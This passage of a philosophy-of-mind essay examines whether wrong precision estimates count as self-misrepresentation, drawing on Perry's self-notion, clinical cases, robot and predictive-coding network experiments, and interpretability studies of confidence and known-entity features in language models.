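The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes Picciuto's objection that nothing in Kriegel's theory stops a perception of green from joining with the judgement "I am experiencing yellow". Picciuto proposes that the higher-order part instead quotes the perception, which would make such a mismatch impossible. The clinical hypothesis, however, needs mismatches to be possible. If self-representation always worked by quotation, a wrong precision estimate could not be an example of it, because the estimate would always match the signal.

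### Does attention require a self-representation?

States can also represent something as one's own without representing themselves, and most work on this starts from the philosopher John Perry. Kidd (2011) uses Perry's ideas about context to explain how a state could represent itself. In *The Philosopher and the Beetle*, Wotton (2024) uses Perry to reach a much broader conclusion, that any predictive system capable of attention can explicitly represent itself as an agent, which would include beetles if they are such systems.

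Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had been thinking about himself all along, but only realising this would make him blush and clean up the mess. The difference between representing someone who happens to be oneself and representing oneself as oneself is therefore the effect on action.

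Perry explains this effect by a "self-notion". Some ways of getting information, such as sensing where one's limbs are, normally provide information only about oneself, and some actions, such as scratching an itch, normally affect only the agent that performs them. The self-notion is the store of information gained in those ways, and it guides those actions.

Wotton argues that every predictive agent has a self-notion, because signals from the agent's own body guide the simple movements, such as muscle contractions, on which all action depends. The self-notion can be wrong, as when a person feels flushed without blushing, so the agent will sometimes mispredict its own body. In the standard predictive theory, attention raises the gain on precise prediction errors, so an agent capable of attention can raise the gain on errors about itself. Wotton adds that agents explicitly represent whatever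 they attend to, and concludes that such an agent can explicitly represent itself.

The step from attention to explicit representation is weak. Wotton counts information as explicit if it is physically present in the system, has a meaning and can be decoded. The predictions the agent attends to meet this standard because they are physically present and higher levels of the hierarchy interpret them, but so do many predictions the agent does not attend to. If the standard is right, the self-notion could be explicit without attention, and if it is too lenient, attention has not been shown to make anything explicit.

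It is also unclear whether the *self* becomes explicit. A beetle senses the position of only its own legs, so its brain doesn't need to record whose legs they are. A prediction error might mean only that a leg is lower than expected. Raising the gain gives this error more influence, but doesn't make it represent whose leg it is. Perry had two ways of thinking about one shopper and had to connect them, whereas the beetle may have only one way of keeping track of its legs.

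Wotton could answer that anything in the self-notion counts as a self-representation because of what it does, even if no part of it means "me", though this would make the conclusion much less surprising. Wotton considers the objection that the requirements for a self-notion are so weak that even a robot vacuum cleaner might have one, and replies that an *explicit* self-notion requires more. But a robot that stores readings from its wheels, uses them to steer and gives them less weight when they become unreliable seems to meet the stricter requirements too, provided it counts as a predictive agent.

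Wotton sees four possible responses:

| Response | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Reject the standard predictive theory of attention | Attention as the adjustment of precision |
| Accept that explicit self-representation is common | The intuition that most animals lack it |
| Reject Perry's theory | The account of self-knowledge based on self-notions |
| Limit predictive processing to some organisms | The theory's claim to cover all adaptive, self-organising systems |

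Wotton tentatively prefers to limit predictive processing, perhaps to certain brains. That would exclude the beetle, but it would not affect the clinical question, because the patients are human and the clinical theories assume that human brains are predictive. A less drastic response is to keep Perry's theory and deny that attending to a bodily signal makes the agent explicit.

Even if Wotton's argument succeeds, the agent is represented by the prediction about the body, or by its error, rather than by the precision estimate, which determines how much the error matters. Someone who assigns too much precision to a signal from their arm would be attending to themselves too much, which is different from having a false belief about themselves.

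### What the disorders add

Not all of the disorders support the view that precision errors misrepresent the system's own state. Errors about volatility are the clearest evidence against that view as a general claim, because they concern how fast the world changes.

Errors about sensory precision raise the same problem as the fog. Researchers can sometimes identify the source of the noise. When people misjudged scattered lines, much of the noise was in the lines, whereas comparisons between central and peripheral vision vary the part of the eye that receives the picture. But in both cases, the person's brain may use only the total noise. If so, a psychologist can correctly trace a mistake to the person's eyes, even though nothing in the person's brain distinguishes noise from the eyes from noise in the picture.

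The variance in signals from the heart may come partly from the heart and partly from the nerves, but all of it comes from the person. Bodily signals therefore give the best support for saying that a wrong precision estimate concerns the person's own states, at least if "the system" means the whole body. If it means only the brain, the heart is outside the system. The clinical evidence is also weak here, because Smith and colleagues' heartbeat task could not distinguish a wrong precision estimate from noisy signals.

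Mistaking one's own act for someone else's looks more like an error about oneself. Brown and colleagues' simulated agent made this mistake when it inferred an opposing force that was not there. The mistake could be an error in precision or a consequence of one, and a simpler example makes it easier to tell which.

Suppose someone presses on their own finger with a force of 3 newtons, and nothing else touches it. Their sense of touch accurately registers 3 newtons, but their brain had forecast only 2. The extra newton could mean that they pressed harder than forecast or that something else is pressing too. If the brain expects outside forces to average 0, the best estimate is:

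outside force = (force felt − forecast) × outside variance / (outside variance + forecast variance)

Here the outside variance is how much outside forces vary, and the forecast variance is how far the person's own force tends to differ from the forecast. The table compares a healthy person with three people who make different mistakes.

| Case | Forecast of own force | Forecast variance | Outside variance | Outside force inferred |
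|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 2 newtons | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 newtons |
| Too much confidence in the forecast | 2 newtons | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 newtons |
| Outside forces seem too variable | 2 newtons | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.75 newtons |
| Poor forecast, correct variances | 0 newtons | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 newtons |

All three people attribute three times as much force to the outside world as the healthy person does. The person with a poor forecast makes this mistake without any wrong precision estimate, as some forward-model theories of schizophrenia would suggest. In the other two, a wrong precision estimate causes the mistake, but one of those estimates is of how much outside forces vary. A precision error can therefore lead someone to mistake their own act for someone else's, but the mistake can also happen without one.

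The person who is overconfident in the forecast is the most interesting case for self-representation. Their precision estimate concerns how well they predict their own force, so outside conditions such as fog do not add to the noise. The brain also has to separate the force it produces from force that comes from elsewhere, which it does not have to do when estimating the total noise in a foggy view. This separation affects what the person does next, as Perry's account requires, because someone who feels an outside push may resist it or look for whoever is pushing. But the division between the two forces is what represents one of them as the person's own, and the wrong precision only puts that division in the wrong place.

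People can make a similar mistake about their thoughts. Some people with schizophrenia experience thought insertion, in which a thought in their own mind does not seem to be theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a problem for theories that every conscious state comes with the thought "I am in this mental state." A defender could reply that these patients accept that they are *having* the thought and deny only that they produced it. Either way, a person can be aware of one of their own states without representing it as fully their own. An accurate estimate of a signal's precision would therefore not guarantee that the brain represents the signal as its own.

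## Wrong precision estimates in artificial networks

Researchers can read and change every value inside an artificial network, which they cannot do with a patient's brain, so it is easier to find out whether a network has a wrong precision estimate. Poor performance or a false answer is not enough to show this, because a network that has no precision estimate may still give false answers if it learned from false data.

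A close analogue of aberrant precision needs three things. The network must have an internal variable that estimates how reliable its own signals are. It must use the variable as a reliability estimate, for instance by relying less on a signal when the estimate is low. Researchers must also be able to measure the actual reliability of those signals and show that the estimate differs from it.

### Networks that learn a variance

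Some networks predict both a value and how far off the prediction is likely to be. During training, they adjust their connections to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For a predicted value m, a predicted variance v and an actual value y, the loss is:

loss = ½ ln v + (y − m)²/(2v)

Large errors cost more when v is small, because the network was too sure of itself. The term ½ ln v keeps the network from excusing every error by predicting an enormous variance. If the squared error averages E, the average loss changes with v at this rate:

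slope = 1/(2v) − E/(2v²)

The slope is negative when v is below E, positive when v is above E, and 0 when they are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when v equals the average squared error. (Taken with respect to the precision, 1/v, the slope is the average second-order error from Granier and colleagues' model with its sign reversed.)

Training can only match v to the errors on the training data, so v will be too small for new data if the network overfits. A network overfits when it learns the noise in its training examples as well as the pattern behind them. Suppose its squared error averages 0.1 on those examples and 1.0 on new data. Training will set v to 0.1, so the network's precision estimate will be 10 when it should be 1. If the network combined its signals with a prior whose precision is 1, it would give a prediction error a weight of 0.91 instead of 0.5.

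A simple model can produce these errors. Suppose someone fits a straight-line formula with 9 adjustable weights to 11 readings whose noise has a variance of 0.55. On average, the squared error will be 0.1 on those readings and 1.0 on new readings taken under the same conditions. Of that 1.0, 0.55 comes from noise in the new readings and 0.45 from weights that were fitted partly to noise in the original ones. A v of 0.1 is therefore too low, whether it is meant to estimate the noise alone (0.55) or the error of the model's predictions on new readings (1.0).

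The 0.45 comes from the model itself, while the noise may come from outside. But as with the drivers in fog, a network could learn the correct total without separating the two.

### Robots that freeze or repeat themselves

Several experiments have used recurrent networks, in which activity at one moment feeds into the next, to control robots and imitate psychiatric symptoms. In *Spontaneous Prediction Error Generation in Schizophrenia*, Yamashita and Tani (2012) trained a small humanoid robot to move a block up and down if the block was on the left, and backward and forward if it was on the right. The network predicted the robot's joint angles and the block's position, and a few higher-level units encoded which routine the robot was following. If someone moved the block, the prediction error changed the activity of these units until the robot switched routines.

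After training, Yamashita and Tani added random noise to the connections between the higher and lower levels. With a little noise, the robot still behaved normally, but its prediction errors sometimes rose although nothing around it had changed, and the higher-level units sometimes switched for no good reason. With more noise, the robot froze in one posture or kept repeating the same action. Yamashita and Tani compare the unexplained errors to the feeling that something is wrong, which people have in the early stages of schizophrenia, and the unexplained switching to the feeling that an outside force is affecting one's actions.

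The noise made this network's predictions less reliable, but the network had no variable for variance or precision, so it could not have a wrong precision estimate. The experiment suggests that some symptoms researchers explain by aberrant precision could arise without it, at least if the resemblance between the robot and the patients is more than superficial.

In *A Neurorobotics Simulation of Autistic Behavior Induced by Unusual Sensory Precision*, Idei, Murata and colleagues (2018) used a network that did predict variances, with the loss given above. Their robot learned four ball games with a human partner. It could return a ball that came from the right or from the left, roll the ball in front of itself, or move its arms up and down while the partner played. Two higher-level units encoded the current game. They changed in response to errors in predicting the ball's position, and the network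 divided these errors by the predicted variance.

After the robot had learned the games, the researchers multiplied or divided its predicted variances by about 55 or 3,000, with a floor of 0.00001. They then started the robot on one game while the partner played another. In 120 trials at each setting, all four changes made abnormal movements more common.

When the predicted variance was too high, the robot discounted its errors and kept to the original game. In one trial, it froze after the partner changed games. When the predicted variance was too low, the errors had an enormous influence, and the higher-level units changed rapidly but then got stuck at an unsuitable value even though the errors were still large. In one such trial, the robot repeated a movement it had never learned. Freezing and repetition occurred in both conditions.

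For autism research, this means inflexible behaviour does not show whether a person's sensory precision estimate is too high or too low. The size of their prediction errors might show this, and Idei and colleagues suggest looking for signs of those errors in brain activity and in what patients report. The result also complicates Van de Cruys and colleagues' idea that repetitive behaviour makes the world more predictable, since the robot's errors stayed large while it repeated itself. However, the robot saw only the ball, whereas a person flapping their hands can watch them move.

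The robot's network used a precision estimate to weight errors. That estimate was almost certainly wrong after a 3,000-fold change, although the researchers did not compare the original variances with the robot's actual errors. As with the birdsong agent, the researchers created the mismatch themselves, so the experiment cannot explain how one would develop. *Simulating Developmental and Individual Differences of Drawing Behavior in Children* describes a related model that also has a parameter for scaling sensory precision directly.

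### A wrong estimate that the network learned

In a later experiment, the wrong estimate developed during training. For *Homogeneous Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability Induces Overfitting to Sensory Noise*, Idei, Murata and colleagues (2020) recorded a robot's movements during two ball games and added noise with a variance of 0.002 to the recordings. A network that estimated the noise correctly would therefore predict that variance.

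The researchers varied how much the artificial neurons differed in excitability (how easily they become active), rather than altering the predicted variance. Networks with very similar neurons overfitted. They made smaller errors than the other networks on the training recordings but larger errors on new ones, and the variance they predicted was significantly below 0.002. They also predicted about the same variance for new recordings as for familiar ones, so their estimates did not reflect the larger errors they made on new recordings.

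In live play, robots with these networks returned the ball less often and adapted less well when it changed sides. Yet when the networks ran on their own predictions, without outside input, they reproduced the movements they had learned in every trial. The robots' difficulties were therefore not due to a failure to learn the games.

This experiment comes closest to meeting all three requirements. The network estimated variance and used the estimate to weight its errors, and the researchers knew the true value because they had added the noise. It is less clear that the wrong estimate caused the robot's inflexibility. Having similar neurons also led to stronger connections and narrower, more separate representations of the two games. Idei and colleagues think these narrow representations made the network too confident about which game it was playing. Researchers could test whether the wrong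 estimate caused the inflexibility by resetting the predicted variance to 0.002 and changing nothing else. If the robot still failed to adapt, the low variance estimate would not be the main cause.

The experiment shows that a wrong precision estimate can develop even if the mechanism that learns precision is working as designed. In people, the original difference could therefore be in some other property of the brain's cells. The artificial neurons are highly simplified, so the experiment can't show whether this happens in autism. But Idei and colleagues cite a study in which autistic people's perceptual learning was too specific to the examples they had practised on, and became less specific when the researchers added a dummy trial.

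### Learning to attenuate one's own touch and movement

Brown and colleagues built the simulated agent that pressed on itself so that it had to lower its sensory precision to move. Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, asked whether a network could learn sensory attenuation instead. They trained a simulated robot on 24 movement patterns in two versions, one in which an object moved with the robot's hand and one in which it moved independently.

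After training, the network's sensory areas responded less when the object followed the hand. This happened because their priors had become more precise; the network had not lowered its sensory precision. Either change would reduce the weight on a prediction error. The network gave sensory errors a fixed weight, so it could attenuate them without underestimating how reliable its sensory input was.

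Wiese claims that action requires the brain to misrepresent its sensory precision. If brains attenuate sensations the way this network does, they need not misrepresent the noise in their senses. But the robot does not refute Wiese, because a separate motor controller moved its joints towards the predicted angles. It could have moved without any attenuation, which Wiese thinks a person could not do.

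The researchers also changed a setting that determines how strongly priors constrain each area. With weaker constraints in the sensory areas, the network reproduced its training data more accurately but no longer learned to attenuate properly, somewhat like the patients who matched forces more accurately. However, the experiment does not show that the network's precision estimates were wrong, because the researchers had no independent value to compare with the learned priors.

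### Precision in predictive coding networks

Engineers also build predictive coding networks for ordinary tasks such as recognising images. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network learns from the errors. Although precision is important in the theory, Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* that nearly all of these networks fix every precision at 1. That value might be wrong for a network's signals, but it is not something the network estimated.

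Other designs vary the precision for a purpose other than estimating reliability. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to control how strongly the error at the output affects the rest of the network.

Baskakovs and colleagues built a network that updates its precisions as it learns, using the same kind of filter that researchers fit to patients' choices. In its basic form, the size of the errors doesn't directly affect precision. Suppose each observation adds 1 to a layer's precision, and the layer's variance grows by 0.5 between observations. The precision will settle at 2, however accurate the layer's predictions are. At that point the variance is 0.5 and grows to 1, which lowers the precision to 1, and the next observation raises it back to 2.

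The researchers made precision depend on the errors by giving each unit a second unit that tracks volatility, which rises when squared errors are larger than expected. They switched this feature off in their main experiments, where the network learned to recognise pictures of clothing. The network learned faster than the alternatives from small amounts of data and recovered faster when the labels changed, but because the feature was off, these results do not show that it had learned how reliable its signals were.

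The researchers let the precisions change during a simpler task, in which the network sorted points on intertwined spirals. The precisions rose by several orders of magnitude, most in the deepest layer. A 16-layer network classified the points more accurately when its precisions were fixed.

The network has a precision variable and uses it, but the lower accuracy does not show that the learned precisions were wrong. They may have risen because the errors really had become tiny, and Baskakovs and colleagues suspect that the trouble lies in how the network uses precision to change its connections. To show that the precisions were wrong, they would need to compare the variance each layer predicts with its actual errors. If the predicted variance is right, it should equal the average squared change in the layer's estimate plus the variance that remains after the change.

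### Confidence before and after post-training

Language models have no variable designed to represent precision, but they assign a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, researchers can treat the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option.

A base model has only learned to continue text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after post-training on questions from 57 subjects. They grouped the answer options by probability into bands 10 percentage points wide, then compared the average probability in each band with how often its options were correct. For example, if options with a probability of 90% were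 correct 70% of the time, the gap would be 20 points. The calibration error is the average gap, with more weight on bands that contain more options.

| Model | Correct answers, base | Correct answers, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 7 points | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 6 points | 11 points |
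| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 4 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 4 points | 14 points |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 6 points | 42 points |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 10 points | 25 points |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. The calibration error rose by an average of 15.8 points, of which post-training itself accounted for 13.1 and the conversational format for the rest.

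The researchers then showed each model a question with a suggested answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They presented the same answer either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on the measure of confidence. The answer was equally likely to be correct in both cases, so at least one of the two confidence levels must have been wrong. The models were better calibrated when the answer appeared to come from the user.

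These results show a mismatch between confidence and reliability, but not that a model uses the probability of an answer as an estimate of its reliability. A model normally gives whichever option has the highest probability. It computes these probabilities from scores, and doubling every score makes it more confident without changing its choice. For example, if there are two options and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 88%, which rises to 98% when the scores are doubled. Post-training could therefore make a model overconfident partly by scaling up its scores, even if the scores still ranked its answers correctly by reliability.

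The way researchers grade answers may contribute to overconfidence in language models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess among four options averages 0.25 points, so guessing is always better than declining. If a wrong answer lost a point, a blind guess would average −0.5, and answering would raise the model's expected score only if it had a better than even chance of being right.

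Training with such scores could teach a model to answer every question even if it had an accurate internal estimate of its chances of being right. Such a model would be more like the patient who misapplies a correct precision estimate than the one whose estimate is wrong. *BaseCal* (2026) offers some support for this possibility, because it recovers better-calibrated confidence from a model's internal activity with the help of the base model. But the network may not use the information that researchers can extract from it.

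### Changing a model's confidence from inside

To find an internal estimate, researchers have to look at the model's activity as it processes text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how one version of Gemma 3 arrives at a confidence rating. They gave the model a factual question and its own earlier answer, and asked it to choose a rating such as "almost certain".

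The model seemed to form an estimate before it reached the request for a rating, because activity at the line break just after the answer affected the rating. When the researchers copied this activity from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the model gave a lower rating, although neither the question nor the answer had changed. Copying in the other direction raised the rating. Copying between two questions with similar confidence had less effect, so the disruption from copying did not fully explain the change.

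This experiment is unusually informative because it changes the estimate without changing how likely the answer is to be correct. If the original rating was right for that kind of answer, the new one is wrong. The activity also contained information about the rating that the answer's word probabilities did not, so it was not just a copy of them. However, the researchers measured only the model's reported confidence, which need not affect anything else the model does.

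Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence also affects the decision to answer. They gave four models 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions and measured the models' confidence. They then repeated the questions with an extra option for declining to answer. The models tended to decline questions they had been less confident about. Confidence predicted which questions they declined far better than the questions' difficulty or subject matter did.

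The researchers also calculated the difference between Gemma 3's average internal activity when it was confident and when it was not. They used only questions it had answered correctly, so that the difference would not simply reflect whether it was right. Adding this difference to the model's activity made it decline to answer less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often.

This is fairly good evidence that the model uses an estimate of its reliability. But the researchers chose the confident questions by looking for a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the activity they added might encode a tendency to answer rather than an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. They found that the effect came mainly from shifting probability from declining to the answers, but a stronger tendency to answer would also do that.

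The experiment also does not show that the models' own estimates were wrong. The researchers rescaled the models' output probabilities to match their accuracy on a separate set of questions, so this measure was well calibrated by design. The models' stated confidence helped to predict when they would decline to answer, even after accounting for the output probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Models, like people, may therefore rely on more than one estimate.

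### Features for known and unknown names

A model asked about an obscure footballer can respond that it has no information or make something up. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for internal features that affect which response it gives. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear in response to one kind of input. The paper classed players, films, cities and songs as known if Gemma 2 got at least two facts about them right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

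They found one feature that was active almost exclusively for known names and another for unknown ones. The first responded to "Michael Jordan" and the second to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". This pattern held for all four kinds of name. The "unknown" feature was also more active for songs released after the model's training, as expected if it tracks what the model can recall.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also make the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect, but it sometimes made the model invent an answer, as it did for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it normally declined to answer questions about.

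The cause of the false answer matters more here than the answer itself. The "known" feature was active for a name about which the model had no facts to recall, so the model answered. If the feature's role is to indicate whether the model can recall facts about a name, it was wrong in this case, and the researchers had a separate measure of what the model could recall. The example therefore comes close to meeting all three requirements. But the researchers caused the misfire, so it does not show how often such features misfire without intervention.

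Another of their results suggests that a model's internal signals are sometimes misleading even without any interference. Among answers that an earlier Gemma model did give, one feature was more active before the wrong answer in about 73% of pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, so it would be misleading in about a quarter of such pairs. The researchers did not test whether this feature affected the model's answers. It also responded to text about things that nobody knew yet, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation, so it may represent missing information in general rather than the limits of the model's own knowledge.

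To answer a question about a player, parts of the model called attention heads retrieve facts from its activity at the player's name. Strengthening the "unknown" feature makes these heads attend less to the name, and strengthening the "known" feature makes them attend more. Changing either feature can therefore alter the model's ability to recall facts as well as its estimate of that ability. If the model then declines to answer about a famous player, it may have underestimated what it could recall, or it may have lost the ability to recall it.

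### Changing reliability and the estimate separately

Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing the estimate and the actual reliability independently. This would be simplest in a robot whose network predicts variances. They could add noise to the camera's signals to make them less reliable, and shift the predicted variance to change the estimate. Idei and colleagues' 2018 experiment changed only the estimate.

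If the variable works as a precision estimate, the effect of changing it should depend on the actual noise. In the worked examples with a prior precision of 1, raising the estimate from 0.25 to 4 reduces the average squared error from 0.65 to 0.20 when the actual precision is 4, but increases it from 0.80 to 2.60 when the actual precision is 0.25. Damage that only made the network worse would increase the error in both cases.

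A similar experiment is possible in a language model, because the features for known and unknown names appear in earlier layers than the attention heads that retrieve the facts. Researchers could lower the model's reliability without changing its estimate by disabling only those heads. They could change the estimate without affecting reliability by altering the features while keeping the heads' attention fixed as in a normal run. They could check the actual reliability by requiring the model to answer every question. If the model uses the features to estimate what it can recall, it should behave as follows when it is free to decline.

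| Can the model retrieve the facts? | What the features indicate | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Known | Gives the correct answer |
| Yes | Unknown | Declines, although it could have answered correctly |
| No | Known | Invents an answer |
| No | Unknown | Declines |

The model would also behave this way if the features were only a switch for declining to answer. Researchers should test whether the features affect other behaviour that should depend on reliability. A model that treats a name as unknown should also report lower confidence, look the name up if it has a search tool, and accept a user's different answer more readily. Ferrando and colleagues partly tested this by asking the model whether it was sure it knew a name. Strengthening the "known" feature made "yes" slightly more likely for unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made it less likely for known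 ones. But they did not hold the heads' attention constant, so these changes could have come from what the model could retrieve.
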